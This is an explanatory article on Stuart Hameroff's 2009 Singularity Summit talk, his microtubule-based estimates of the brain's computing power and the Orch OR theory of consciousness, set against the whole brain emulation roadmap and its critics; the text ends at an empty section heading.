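# Stuart Hameroff's 2009 Singularity Summit talk on microtubules, consciousness and brain emulation

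## The summit, the speaker and the idea of copying a brain

On 3 October 2009, Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, gave a short talk in New York at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on artificial intelligence and the future of technology. The talk, "Neural Substrates of Consciousness and the 'Conscious Pilot' Model", was about how the brain produces consciousness. The "conscious pilot" is his name for a moving zone of synchronized neurons that, in his model, turns automatic processing into conscious processing. Many in the audience hoped that engineers would one day copy human brains into computers, and Hameroff disputed two beliefs behind that hope. The first is that a neuron works roughly like a switch, so engineers can work out how powerful a computer they need by counting neurons and their connections. The second is that computation among neurons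 makes a brain conscious, so a computer running the same computation would be conscious too.

The Singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which machines exceed human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. The science journalist Carl Zimmer (2010), who went to the summit as a curious skeptic, traced the term to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicting that people would merge with machine intelligence and so escape the limits of their bodies. Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the nonprofit Singularity Institute founded the summit in 2006, according to *Singularity Summit*, a page on the event's history from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the Singularity Institute later became.

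The first three Singularity Summits took place around San Francisco. The fourth was held on 3 and 4 October 2009 in Kaufmann Hall at the 92nd Street Y in New York (Singularity Institute, 2009). More than 800 people came to hear some thirty talks and panels, according to David Orban's review in Andy Ross's digest of the press coverage, *Singularity Summit 2009*. In KurzweilAI's announcement, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the institute's president, Michael Vassar, said the program would cover quantum computing and "deeper philosophical issues of consciousness such as mind uploading", the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. The announcement billed Hameroff as a "consciousness theorist".

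Hameroff spoke late on the first morning. *Conference sessions* (2009), a schedule one attendee posted a few days earlier, lists Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at 9:35 and the neuroengineer Randal Koene at 10:00, both arguing for copying brains. Two talks on building general artificial intelligence came next. Hameroff had the slot from 11:35 to 11:55, and the physicist Michael Nielsen followed him with an introduction to quantum computing.

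### What an emulation would copy

A neuron is a cell that signals with electricity. At rest, its inside is negatively charged relative to its surroundings. Input from other neurons can raise the voltage, and when it rises far enough the cell fires, sending a brief spike down its axon, the fiber that carries its output. The axon meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a narrow gap. The spike releases chemicals that cross the gap and open channels in the next cell's membrane. Charged particles flow through these channels and shift that cell's voltage. The neuroengineer Ed Boyden explained much of this to the summit audience on the first afternoon. By then, Jata (2009) had started an online exchange of attendees' notes in *Singularity Summit*, where another attendee, Bryan Bishop, typed out long stretches of Boyden's and Sandberg's talks.

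Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working software copy of it. Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for this, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the year before the summit. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), it served as the field's reference document for about fifteen years. In New York, Sandberg presented the project as engineering that could go ahead without a theory of the mind. If researchers know how the parts of a brain behave and how they are arranged in a particular brain, the behavior of the whole should follow, even if no one can explain memory or intelligence.

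The first step is to scan the brain. Sandberg said the consensus was that this requires a resolution of at least 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter). Machines with finer resolution already existed, but they could scan only tiny pieces of tissue, and a human brain fills about 1.4 liters. His favorite instrument, a microscope at Texas A&M University that images brain tissue as a knife shaves it away, had scanned an entire mouse brain, but at a coarser resolution because it used ordinary light.

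The next step is reconstruction, which means working out which branch belongs to which cell and where the synapses are. Sandberg warned that pictures of single neurons in empty space are misleading, because real tissue is tightly packed and every image contains branches from many cells. He said graduate students could do the tracing by hand, but a whole brain would need software.

To turn the traced map into a model, a program must then give each piece of each neuron equations for how its voltage changes, and infer from the image whether each synapse excites or inhibits. Modelers commonly divide a neuron into compartments, short sections that each have one voltage. Sandberg thought existing models of this kind were good.

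Last, a computer runs the result. Sandberg cited a record simulation of 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, joined by 11 billion synapses. According to Jata, he estimated that a realistic emulation of a human brain would need 100 teraflops, or a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second, and considered this possible if designers built supercomputers with emulation in mind.

A more recent essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, divides brain emulation into two largely independent problems: reading out the state of a particular brain, and knowing the rules by which neurons compute. A perfect scan is useless without the rules. Hameroff mainly disputed the rules, because he thought neuroscientists had left out most of the computing a neuron does.

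Sandberg's answer to how detailed the copy must be rested on scale separation, the premise that detail below some level averages out. He used the example of a gas. Nobody can track every molecule, but their combined motions produce a pressure and a volume, and an engineer who knows those can ignore the molecules. If the brain has a similar break between its levels, an emulation can start just above the break and ignore everything below. Choosing the level also involves a trade-off. Data at the lowest levels take little understanding to collect but enormous computing power to simulate. A model built from simplified neurons takes much less computing power, but its builders must first know which details they can safely leave out.

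Sandberg was optimistic about the premise but called it a scientific question still to be resolved. He said of the lower levels, "Hopefully we don't have to deal with quantum states." He had been blunter a year earlier. According to *Convergence08* (2008), a blog report of a previous talk, he allowed that emulation might have to go down to the molecular or even the quantum level, but added that no neuroscientist he knew took the quantum possibility seriously.

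Koene later explained more fully why he would not model a brain down to its molecules. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview about the roadmap's assumptions, including scale separation, he thought it unlikely that anyone would need to map every protein in a brain. Researchers would instead study the molecules in representative pieces of tissue, learn how they affect what an instrument can measure, and set the emulation's parameters accordingly. This plan is sensible if molecules do the same job in every neuron of a given type, but it fails if they hold information specific to one person, because samples from elsewhere could not supply it.

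Hameroff believed that the molecules in microtubules might matter. A microtubule is a hollow protein tube that gives a cell its shape and carries material inside it. Its wall is a regular lattice of many copies of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules are found in cells throughout the body, and they pull the chromosomes apart when a cell divides. Each tube is about 25 nanometers across and each tubulin unit measures less than ten, so a scan at Sandberg's minimum resolution might detect a tube but could hardly show the state of each unit. If those states matter, the roadmap leaves out detail that an emulation would need.

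Sandberg conceded to the audience that he did not know whether a complete simulation of a brain would amount to a mind, and said he wanted to build one and find out. The philosopher David Chalmers, who spoke that afternoon, was more confident. Zimmer reports him joking that uploading would be a poor deal for anyone who came out a zombie, a being that behaves normally but feels nothing. But Chalmers saw no difference in principle between neurons and silicon.

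Koene discussed why anyone should want the technology. Khan (2009), in a blog review of the talks titled *Singularity Summit 2009*, called Koene's talk the "ought" to Sandberg's "is". According to The New Atlantis's blog at the time, Koene argued that longer lives would not cure human fragility, because accidents would still kill people and their intellects would stay as limited as before. The only remedy, he said, was to end the mind's dependence on a single physical medium by copying its information and keeping backups. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, mentions an informal poll in which the vast majority of workshop participants at the summit thought emulation was a safer route to artificial general intelligence.

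### An anesthesiologist's computer

Hameroff studied chemistry, physics and mathematics at the University of Pittsburgh and then medicine in Philadelphia. He became interested in microtubules there in the early 1970s, when he spent a summer in a cancer laboratory watching cells divide. He was struck by how precisely microtubules separated the chromosomes, and he told The Daily Grail that he thought they must be processing information to do this. The lattice of tubulin also reminded him of the switching arrays in a computer. The University of Arizona's *Biographical Sketch* (2016) recounts that he proposed microtubules as the source of biological intelligence and perhaps of consciousness. He joined Arizona's anesthesiology faculty in 1977, helped to start a long-running series of conferences on consciousness in Tucson in 1994, and directed the university's Center for Consciousness Studies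 from 2004. Chalmers had directed the center before him, so the two were old colleagues when they both spoke at the summit in New York.

Through the 1980s Hameroff and his collaborators built models in which each tubulin acts as a bit, changing state under the influence of its neighbors in the lattice. He described this work in a book, *Ultimate Computing* (1987). In these models a neuron was a far more powerful device than a switch, but they didn't explain consciousness, which was what he most wanted to explain. Hameroff recalls that when somebody asked him how all this information processing would account for it, he had to admit he didn't know. The questioner sent him to *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), by the British physicist Roger Penrose, who had proposed a quantum mechanism for consciousness but had no brain structure in which it could occur. Hameroff suggested microtubules to him.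 In the mid-1990s they developed orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, the theory that consciousness arises from quantum events in microtubules.

From then on Hameroff had two separate complaints against people who compared brains with computers, and he sometimes put them bluntly. *Being the skunk at an atheist convention*, his essay about a hostile reception in 2006, mentions a recent talk at Google titled "A new marriage of brain and computer – Why the Singularity is bogus". In the essay, he wrote that advocates of the Singularity assume that consciousness results from interactions among neurons and do not consider anything deeper.

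However, Hameroff had proposed a form of uploading himself, in the last chapter of *Ultimate Computing*, and it was stranger than anything in Sandberg's roadmap. Seven weeks before the summit, he reprinted the chapter in *A lifeboat for consciousness* (2009), a blog post for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. The chapter starts from the idea that a mind's contents may lie in the changing patterns of the brain's tubulin. Lasers, sound probes or tiny devices that home in on particular proteins might read those patterns through a small window in the brain, perhaps at the hippocampus, where memories enter. To receive them, Hameroff suggested an array of about 10^15 tubulin units, grown with the person's own genes and assembled into interconnected microtubules. A large array would collapse under its own weight on Earth, so he proposed putting it in orbit.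 Anesthesiologists would look after its chemistry. The terminally ill might deposit their minds in these "consciousness vaults", and several minds might mingle in one array and never be lonely.

"Yes, this is science fiction", Hameroff concedes in the chapter, and it should not be read as an engineering plan. But it shows where he disagreed with the summit's other speakers. Sandberg wanted to slice a brain, record its structure and run the result as software, whereas Hameroff wanted to read molecular activity and move it into a medium that could carry the same activity. In 1987 he considered both protein and an array of artificial nanoscale devices, possibly superconducting, as that medium. The book's models used no quantum physics, but in the 2009 post he wrote that the chapter applied to quantum processes too and that it had foreshadowed the Singularity.

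In *Interview with Stuart Hameroff*, published that November but conducted before the summit, Dench (2009) asked what could be done about scientists' resistance to new ideas. Hameroff answered that you keep grinding away at them, and "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em". He gave the summit as his example. He said he had been "anathema to AI" since the 1980s because his figures for the computing inside one neuron made matching a brain a much more distant goal. But he said people in the field were moving toward nanotechnology and biological molecules, "and that's where I've been all along." Elsewhere in the interview, he recommended his orbiting arrays over space habitats for human bodies, since the bodies would grow old anyway.

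### What survives of the talk

MIRI's page still lists an audio file of Hameroff's talk, but no transcript. A transcript did exist, since a volunteer marked it as done in the comments under *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, in a batch of six completed by 30 January 2012. The same volunteer had complained earlier that transcripts already sent in had not appeared, and MIRI links to none of the six, which include those of Sandberg's and Chalmers's talks. Neither the Hameroff transcript nor the official abstract, which The New Atlantis (2009) linked to on the day, has been found.

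No recording, transcript or abstract of the talk is available, so the evidence for what Hameroff said on stage comes from a few witnesses. The attendees who took long notes on Sandberg and Boyden left none on Hameroff. The fullest account is The New Atlantis's live blog, whose writer found the talk hard to follow and admitted to tuning out. According to the blog, Hameroff discussed gamma synchrony, in which the electrical activity of many neurons rises and falls together about 30 to 90 times a second, and gave a very large figure for the brain's operations per second on his microtubule model. The blog mentions neither Penrose nor quantum physics. Khan, whose entry on the talk is two short sentences, considered it much the same presentation that Hameroff had given to the atheists in 2006 and "cribbed from Emperor's New Mind", so Penrose's ideas very probably came up.

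## The claim that neurons are far more than switches

Hameroff told the summit that, on his microtubule model, the brain performs 10^25 operations per second, according to The New Atlantis (2009). An operation here is an elementary switching event. The live blog gives only the total, but in writings and interviews from the same year he explained how he reached it and why he thought it mattered. He held that tubulin units process information by switching between states, and that this information affects what the brain does. He concluded that a working copy of a brain must reproduce it, and that a computer sized by counting neurons and synapses would be far too small.

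### The arithmetic

The usual estimate treats each firing of a neuron as one operation at each of its synapses. Hameroff went through the sum for Dench shortly before the summit, with 10^11 neurons, 10^3 synapses per neuron and 10^3 firings a second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 10^3 = 10^17 operations per second

He gave the answer as 10^16 or 10^17. The lower figure follows if neurons fire 100 times a second instead of 1,000.

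In his Lifeboat Foundation post of August 2009, he did a similar sum for the inside of a neuron, which he thought held about 10^7 tubulins. In the 1980s he and his colleagues had assumed that each one switches every billionth of a second. That gave a single neuron 10^16 operations per second, as many as other people gave the entire brain. By 2009 he thought recent evidence pointed to a switching time a hundred times longer:

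10^7 tubulins × 10^7 switches per second = 10^14 operations per second in a neuron

10^14 × 10^11 neurons = 10^25 operations per second in a brain

This matches the figure Hameroff gave on stage, but in 2011 he gave a total ten times higher in a podcast interview, Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*. He raised it tenfold again in *Is your brain really a computer, or is it a quantum orchestra*, an essay from about 2015. In *Stuart Hameroff on Pleasure, Evolution, Microtubules and Consciousness*, Hunt recorded him using the same figures for one neuron in April 2025.

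| Source | Tubulins per neuron | Switches per second | Operations per neuron | Operations per brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s figures, as given in the Lifeboat Foundation post | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^16 | 10^27 |
| Revised figures in the same post, 2009 | 10^7 | 10^7 | 10^14 | 10^25 |
| Skeptiko, 2011 | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^15 | 10^26 |
| Hameroff, about 2015 | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 10^27 |
| Hunt, 2025 | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 10^27 |

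(Where he gave only a figure for one neuron, the last column multiplies it by 10^11.) In the 2009 post, the calculation from the 1980s used ten million tubulins switching a billion times a second. The later essay swaps the two numbers, giving a billion tubulins switching ten million times a second, so the product is the same. None of these totals is a measurement, and 10^25 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction even if the rest of the argument is right.

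Hameroff's figure of 10^25 operations per second is 10^8 to 10^9 times the usual estimate, a gap of 27 to 30 doublings. If it is right, computers would need another 40 to 45 years to close that gap at 18 months per doubling. Sandberg and Bostrom had a similar rule of thumb, that each extra factor of ten adds about five years. Their fastest and slowest hardware trends would widen the range to between 30 and 58 years. In 2008 a supercomputer at Los Alamos had passed 10^15 operations per second, so people who trusted the usual estimate could expect a computer with the brain's processing capacity soon. Hameroff's count moved that goal post, as he called it, decades further away.

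However, the roadmap already included estimates this large. Its table of computing demands runs from 10^15 operations per second, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows single molecules. An emulation that tracks the brain's metabolites would need 10^25, the same as Hameroff's figure. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for it by 2044 on their optimistic trend and by 2087 on their cautious one. They differed from Hameroff mainly in thinking that such detail was probably unnecessary.

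### Switching and computing

Researchers were already disputing whether tubulins switch in the way Hameroff needs. In the abstract of a talk a year after the summit, *Clarifying the Tubulin bit/qubit* (2010), he acknowledged a 2009 physics journal paper by McKemmish and colleagues. They argued that the nature of the switching and the energy it would require made his theory biologically unfeasible. They were criticizing Orch OR, his quantum theory, but the objection also applies to his count, which needs tubulins to flip between states millions of times a second.

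His reason for revising the switching time raises another problem. The Lifeboat Foundation post describes the newer evidence as "collective" excitations of microtubules. If many tubulins move together, multiplying their number by the frequency of the excitations overstates how much independent switching occurs.

Ari Schulman, live-blogging for The New Atlantis, objected that neither the brain nor even a computer has a fundamental unit called an operation. A task that takes one machine a single step can take another thousands. Engineers get around this by choosing a standard task, such as adding two numbers, and counting how many times each machine completes it in a second. Even if the tubulins do switch independently, nobody has a standard task for comparing a tubulin with a synapse.

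The same problem affects the usual estimate, because the number of operations depends on how the neuron is modeled. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the simplest common model of a spiking neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond, while a model that also follows the channels in the membrane can take well over a thousand. So Schulman's objection weakens both 10^17 and 10^25, and any forecast that depends on the ratio between them.

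One can also count physical changes that compute nothing of interest. A glass of water holds nearly 10^25 molecules, and each collides with its neighbors roughly 10^12 times a second. Counting every collision as an operation gives 10^37 operations a second, a trillion times Hameroff's figure for the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom made a related point about computers. A program that emulates an old machine reproduces the bits in its memory and the rules for changing them, but ignores the currents in the circuits, even though the machine would do nothing without them. A change of state matters to an emulation only if a different state would lead to a different result at the level one wants to copy.

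Hameroff's account of memory has the same weakness. He told Hunt that each tubulin can take one of about thirty chemical forms, so a neuron with a billion of them would have room for some five billion bits. But the stones in a gravel path can also be arranged in an enormous number of ways without storing any memories. Tubulins can store memories only if something sets their forms and something later reads them.

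### A cell without synapses

Hameroff's favorite evidence that microtubules do compute is the paramecium, a single-celled creature that lives in ponds. It has no synapses, he told Hunt, yet it swims, finds food, finds a mate and learns, and it uses its microtubules to process the information. The idea is an old one. His essay quotes the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who considered the behavior of single cells in 1951 and wrote, "of nerve there is no trace, but the cytoskeleton might serve". (The cytoskeleton is the cell's internal scaffolding, which includes the microtubules.)

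The example shows that a cell can sense its surroundings and act on them without any synapses. Neurons are unlikely to have lost all such abilities, so a count of synapses may well leave something out. Learning is the least well-established ability on the list, since experimenters have long disagreed about how much paramecia learn.

But the example does not show that microtubules do the processing. The Brain Preservation Foundation lists their conventional jobs, which include moving cilia, the tiny hairs that a paramecium swims with. A paramecium therefore needs microtubules to swim, whether or not they compute. Its best-understood decision takes place in the membrane. When the cell bumps into something, calcium channels open, the voltage changes, the cilia reverse their beat and the cell backs away. Emulation researchers already model this kind of electrical signaling in neurons.

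Hameroff's 2009 figures also create a problem for this claim. If a paramecium has as many tubulins as a neuron, they give it 10^14 operations per second, the 100 teraflops that Sandberg thought would be enough for a human brain. Yet a paramecium does very little with that capacity. Hameroff also holds that microtubules process information in all plant and animal cells, which would give the liver enormous computing power too. Sandberg and Bostrom had raised this problem in 2008 about an even higher microtubule estimate, 10^28 operations per second. They wrote that a large brain seems unnecessary if each cell has so much capacity, especially since neurons use so much energy.

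Hameroff answers that neurons arrange their microtubules differently from other cells. As he explained to Hunt, most cells take their microtubules apart when they divide, but neurons don't divide, so theirs could keep a record for years. In a neuron's cell body and dendrites, the branches that receive its input, microtubules are short and point in both directions. He thinks this makes no sense for a skeleton, comparing it to supporting a body with broken thighbones, and concludes that the microtubules must be there to process information. But the arrangement has at least one explanation that requires no computing, which is transport. The proteins that carry cargo along microtubules each travel in a fixed direction, so the way the microtubules point affects which supplies reach which part of the cell.

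Any of this matters for an emulation only if it affects when a neuron fires. Hameroff (2014) says in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* that it does, and that computations in microtubules regulate membrane and synaptic activity. If he is right, a model that leaves out these computations should predict a neuron's spikes badly, and researchers could look for the error. Even then, Koene's plan of measuring such effects in sample tissue might be enough for an emulation, unless the exact pattern of tubulin states made a difference.

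### How complicated a neuron is

In the 2011 interview with Skeptiko, Hameroff said that treating the brain as 100 billion simple switches is "an insult to neurons". He was right that neurons are more than simple switches, and the best evidence for this came later and does not involve microtubules.

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a study that Beniaguev published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They fed many patterns of input to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output. These networks are made of layers of very simple units, each of which adds up its inputs and passes on a result. If the neuron were a switch, a single unit could imitate it fairly well, but the researchers needed a network five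 to eight layers deep.

The researchers traced most of this depth to the shape of the dendrites and to NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only when a chemical signal arrives and the local voltage is already raised. These channels let a dendritic branch respond to a combination of inputs before the cell body adds up all its inputs. When they removed the channels from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

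The neuron in this study was a simulation with no computation in microtubules, so all of its complexity came from the membrane and the branches. A real neuron may do more, so the study doesn't rule out Hameroff's mechanism. But he can't use the complexity of neurons as evidence for computing in tubulin, because ordinary electrical signaling already produces a lot of complexity.

Sandberg's compartment models allowed for this kind of complexity. The roadmap's estimate for a detailed electrical model of the whole brain is 10^22 operations per second. That is 100,000 times the usual estimate, and it does not include tubulins.

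### What emulation has needed so far

Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls this a central unresolved question and repeats the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. It leaves open the possibility that an emulation must include individual molecules and their shapes, which is close to what Hameroff believes. But it concentrates on electrical activity, synaptic wiring and molecular labels that distinguish types of cells and synapses. It lists glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and gap junctions among the other things that might prove necessary, but not microtubules. Its requirements for a minimal emulation are neurons with compartments, an accurate wiring diagram, realistic learning and chemical modulation.

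Simulations of small animals are the nearest thing to a test of this claim. In his essay of about 2015, Hameroff discussed a simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and a known wiring diagram. He wrote that the real worm forages and mates while the simulated one "just lies there", so something was missing. Simulated worms have since begun to move. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model described in the 2025 report, connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Models of the fruit fly's whole brain, based on its wiring, have correctly predicted how neurons respond in feeding and grooming.

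Hameroff was right that the worm's wiring diagram left something out. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, which the researchers attributed to chemical messages that travel outside the synapses. So at least part of what the diagram left out lies between neurons, not in their skeletons. Still, no model yet reproduces everything a worm does, and we can learn little about what a human memory depends on from a model that reproduces a worm's crawl.

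Computing power has turned out to be a smaller obstacle than people assumed in the argument over goal posts. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom named it as one of the factors most likely to slow emulation. By 2025 a team had run a simplified model at the scale of the human brain on 14,000 graphics chips, and the bigger concerns in the report were memory, connections between chips and, above all, data. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that checking the wiring diagram of one mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, though AI is quickly reducing that cost. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists consider human emulation a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away.

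### Must AI match the brain's count?

Hameroff used his figures to challenge artificial intelligence as well as emulation. According to his essay, AI researchers believed that a suitably organized computer would equal the brain once it reached 10^16 operations per second. Others at the summit linked the two projects less closely. Khan thought emulation seemed to conflict somewhat with the talk of general AI. The New Atlantis reported that Kurzweil, closing the first day, said nobody was claiming that AI would simply be a copied brain. He thought engineers would study the brain to learn how intelligence works.

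The AI systems of 2026 have settled this part of the argument. They write complex software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, yet their basic unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple rule, which makes it much closer to a switch than to a living neuron. They are not brain emulations either. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 report, calls AI architectures fundamentally different from brain models despite the similar vocabulary. Intelligent work also does not require Hameroff's figure of 10^25 operations per second. One of the largest computing clusters in that report, with 100,000 chips, could in theory reach about 10^20, a hundred-thousandth of his figure.

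Hameroff had less at stake here than his talk of goal posts suggests. He told Dench that consciousness probably enhances intelligence. But in the comments under his Lifeboat Foundation post, weeks before the summit, he agreed with a reader that intelligence can exist without consciousness. "We have excellent AI cognitive systems now," he wrote, "but not conscious systems."

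## The claim that computation does not explain consciousness

According to The New Atlantis, Hameroff opened his talk by setting aside what Chalmers calls the "easy problems". These are questions about how a mind does things such as recognize a face, direct attention or control a hand. They may take decades to solve, but researchers know they are looking for a mechanism that performs the function. The "hard problem" is why any of this comes with experience. A complete account of how the brain detects tooth decay and gets a person to see a dentist would still seem to leave open why the tooth hurts.

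Hameroff agreed that neural computation explains a great deal. In the comments under his Lifeboat Foundation post, he wrote that we "more-or-less understand" perception, learning and complex behavior in terms of it. But he pointed out that people do the same things sometimes consciously and sometimes not. On his usual drive to work, he daydreams and is barely aware of the road, yet he considers himself "a perfectly safe driver". When a horn sounds, he becomes aware of the scene and takes charge of the car. He concluded that consciousness is "an added feature to cognition".

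The driving example shows that some computation happens without consciousness, but it doesn't show that no computation is enough for consciousness. The brain is probably computing different things when a driver is daydreaming and when he has heard the horn. After hearing it, he can describe the scene, remember it later and change his plans, while a daydreamer can do little of that. Many neuroscientists think the difference lies in how widely the brain shares information, which is itself a matter of computation.

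### A pilot made of synchronized neurons

Hameroff explains the difference between conscious and unconscious processing with his "conscious pilot" model. In this model, networks of neurons that signal through synapses handle routine tasks without awareness, like an airplane's autopilot.

Some neurons also have gap junctions, protein channels that join the insides of two neighboring cells. Current flows through them, so the voltages of the two cells tend to rise and fall together. In the model, gap junctions open between the dendrites of many neurons, and the group synchronizes at gamma frequencies. Hameroff illustrates this with a toy network in which the group grows from two neurons to six, then nine, then fifteen. As some junctions open and others close, the group changes shape and moves through the brain, across the usual route of signals from axon to dendrite.

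Whatever processing this zone reaches becomes conscious. While the driver daydreams, the zone is elsewhere in the brain, and the networks for seeing and steering work without it. When the horn sounds, the zone moves to those networks. Hameroff means literally that the pilot takes control, because neurons in the zone pool their inputs, which causes some to fire and prevents others from firing.

None of these steps involves quantum physics. In the Lifeboat comments, Hameroff presented the moving zone as the neural correlate of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies it. He gave Orch OR as his opinion on "WHY consciousness occurs in this mobile envelope". A functionalist, someone who thinks the right organization is enough for a mind, could accept the zone and reject the rest, as he has acknowledged. Pooling inputs is also a kind of computation. So the conscious pilot alone gives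 no reason to think that a computer running a faithful emulation would lack experience, provided the emulation included gap junctions. Gap junctions would be hard to scan because the space between the cells narrows there to about three nanometers, less than Sandberg's minimum resolution.

Experimenters have tested part of the model on mice bred without connexin 36, the main protein in gap junctions between neurons of the cortex. The mice had much weaker gamma rhythms and behaved fairly normally, but they did worse at complex learning and memory. Hameroff wondered whether they were running on autopilot. The result fits his model, but a mouse can learn badly for many reasons, and its performance in a maze does not show whether it feels anything. Gap junctions also become much scarcer as the brain matures, and Hameroff concedes that they cannot fully explain how distant regions synchronize so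 precisely.

### Gamma synchrony as a marker

In his talk, Hameroff, an anesthesiologist, called gamma waves the best marker of consciousness. His strongest evidence is that gamma synchrony between the front and back of the cortex disappears under general anesthesia and returns when the patient wakes. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* adds that synchrony between these regions tracks the level of consciousness in people with brain injuries.

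Gamma synchrony had already lost some of its support by 2009. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that consciousness depends on neurons firing together about 40 times a second, and withdrew the idea five years later. *Lateral Information Processing by Spiking Neurons*, which Hameroff co-wrote, attributes this loss of support to a misunderstanding. Researchers had looked for synchronized spikes, but the gamma rhythm that scalp electrodes pick up comes mostly from slower voltage changes in dendrites. This reply is reasonable and fits a model that places consciousness in dendrites.

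Other findings are harder to answer. Gamma activity within a single region can continue or even increase under anesthesia, so at most long-range gamma synchrony can be a marker of consciousness. In 2014 Michael Pitts and colleagues tested seeing a shape separately from using it in a task. Gamma activity rose only when the shape mattered to the task, even though people also saw it when it didn't. They measured the strength of the rhythm and not its synchrony across the brain, so the result doesn't rule out Hameroff's version, but the gamma activity in some earlier studies may have reflected doing the task rather than seeing.

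Even a perfect correlation between synchrony and consciousness would not favor microtubules. *Computing with electromagnetic fields* uses the same evidence to support a rival theory, in which consciousness lies in the brain's electromagnetic field.

### What Orch OR adds

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, which gives way to a single state when someone measures it. Physicists disagree about what causes this reduction, or collapse. Penrose's answer is gravity. He proposes that a mass in a superposition of two positions is unstable and collapses by itself after a time of roughly

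t ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational energy it would take to move the mass from one position to the other. The more mass is in superposition, the sooner it collapses. According to Orch OR, such collapses in microtubules are moments of experience, and ordinary brain activity "orchestrates" them by shaping the quantum states beforehand. Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, connects this to the conscious pilot. Gap junctions would let microtubules in many neurons share one quantum state, and about 40 collapses a second would keep time with the gamma rhythm.

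At 40 collapses per second, one occurs every 25 milliseconds. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review by Ma and Wang (2026), gives the number of tubulins needed as 2 × 10^10, about as many as a few thousand neurons contain. All of them would have to stay in superposition together until the collapse.

Even if all this happened, Ma and Wang think it would not explain why a toothache hurts, because a collapse is a physical event like any other and nobody has derived an experience, such as seeing red, from it. The hard problem that Hameroff raised against computation also applies to his own theory. In *Conscious connection*, a chapter he wrote with Jonathan Powell, he answers that the ingredients of experience belong to the basic structure of the universe and that Penrose's collapse connects them to the brain. This is a postulate, and someone who accepts a basic law linking experience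 to collapse has no obvious reason to rule out a law linking experience to computation. Chalmers, who takes the hard problem as seriously as Hameroff does, favors roughly that kind of computational law.

*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* repeats Bernard Baars and David Edelman's objection that microtubules are also found in plant cells and in parts of the brain that seem to contribute nothing to experience. Hameroff can reply that only microtubules inside the synchronized zone matter. But then the zone accounts for most of the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, and it does so without quantum physics.

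### Quantum states in a warm brain

Decoherence, the loss of a quantum state through contact with its surroundings, usually happens very quickly in anything warm and wet. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long it takes in various brain structures. His times ranged from 10^-13 to 10^-20 seconds, according to *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, and he concluded that ordinary physics is enough to describe how the brain relates to the mind. His estimate for microtubules was 10^-13 seconds, and Orch OR's 25 milliseconds is 250 billion times longer.

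Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had calculated for the wrong superposition. He had assumed positions tens of nanometers apart, whereas Orch OR involves separations about the size of an atomic nucleus, which the surroundings disturb far less. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, much longer than Tegmark's estimate. That is still 250 to 2,500 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse without some further protection. *Quantum Models of Mind* also reports a mistake about temperature in Hameroff's criticism of Tegmark.

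Ma and Wang describe a later version of the theory, from 2014, in which collapses come every ten-millionth of a second, so a quantum state needs to last only that long, much less than in the original. By Penrose's formula, however, a faster collapse requires more mass. Ma and Wang give a figure of 10^15 tubulins, which is a hundred million neurons in one quantum state if each neuron has 10^7 tubulins, as Hameroff said in 2009. That is a far larger state than the original theory needed, and large quantum states are generally harder to protect. The slower rhythms of thought would come from interference between slightly different fast vibrations, just as two nearly identical notes produce a slow throb.

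McKemmish and colleagues' objection to tubulin switching was partly about GTP, a molecule that tubulin splits to release energy. By a rough calculation, if each switch used one GTP molecule, Hameroff's 10^25 operations per second would take about 500 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. In *Clarifying the Tubulin bit/qubit*, his 2010 defense, Hameroff denied that the theory works as they described and said they "merely disprove their own misrepresentation". He proposed that quantum information could instead be held in helical paths around the microtubule, along which the physicist Anirban Bandyopadhyay had reported unusually easy conduction. If that is right, the energy objection fails, but conduction along a path doesn't show that the path can hold a superposition.

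### Light, rats and mice

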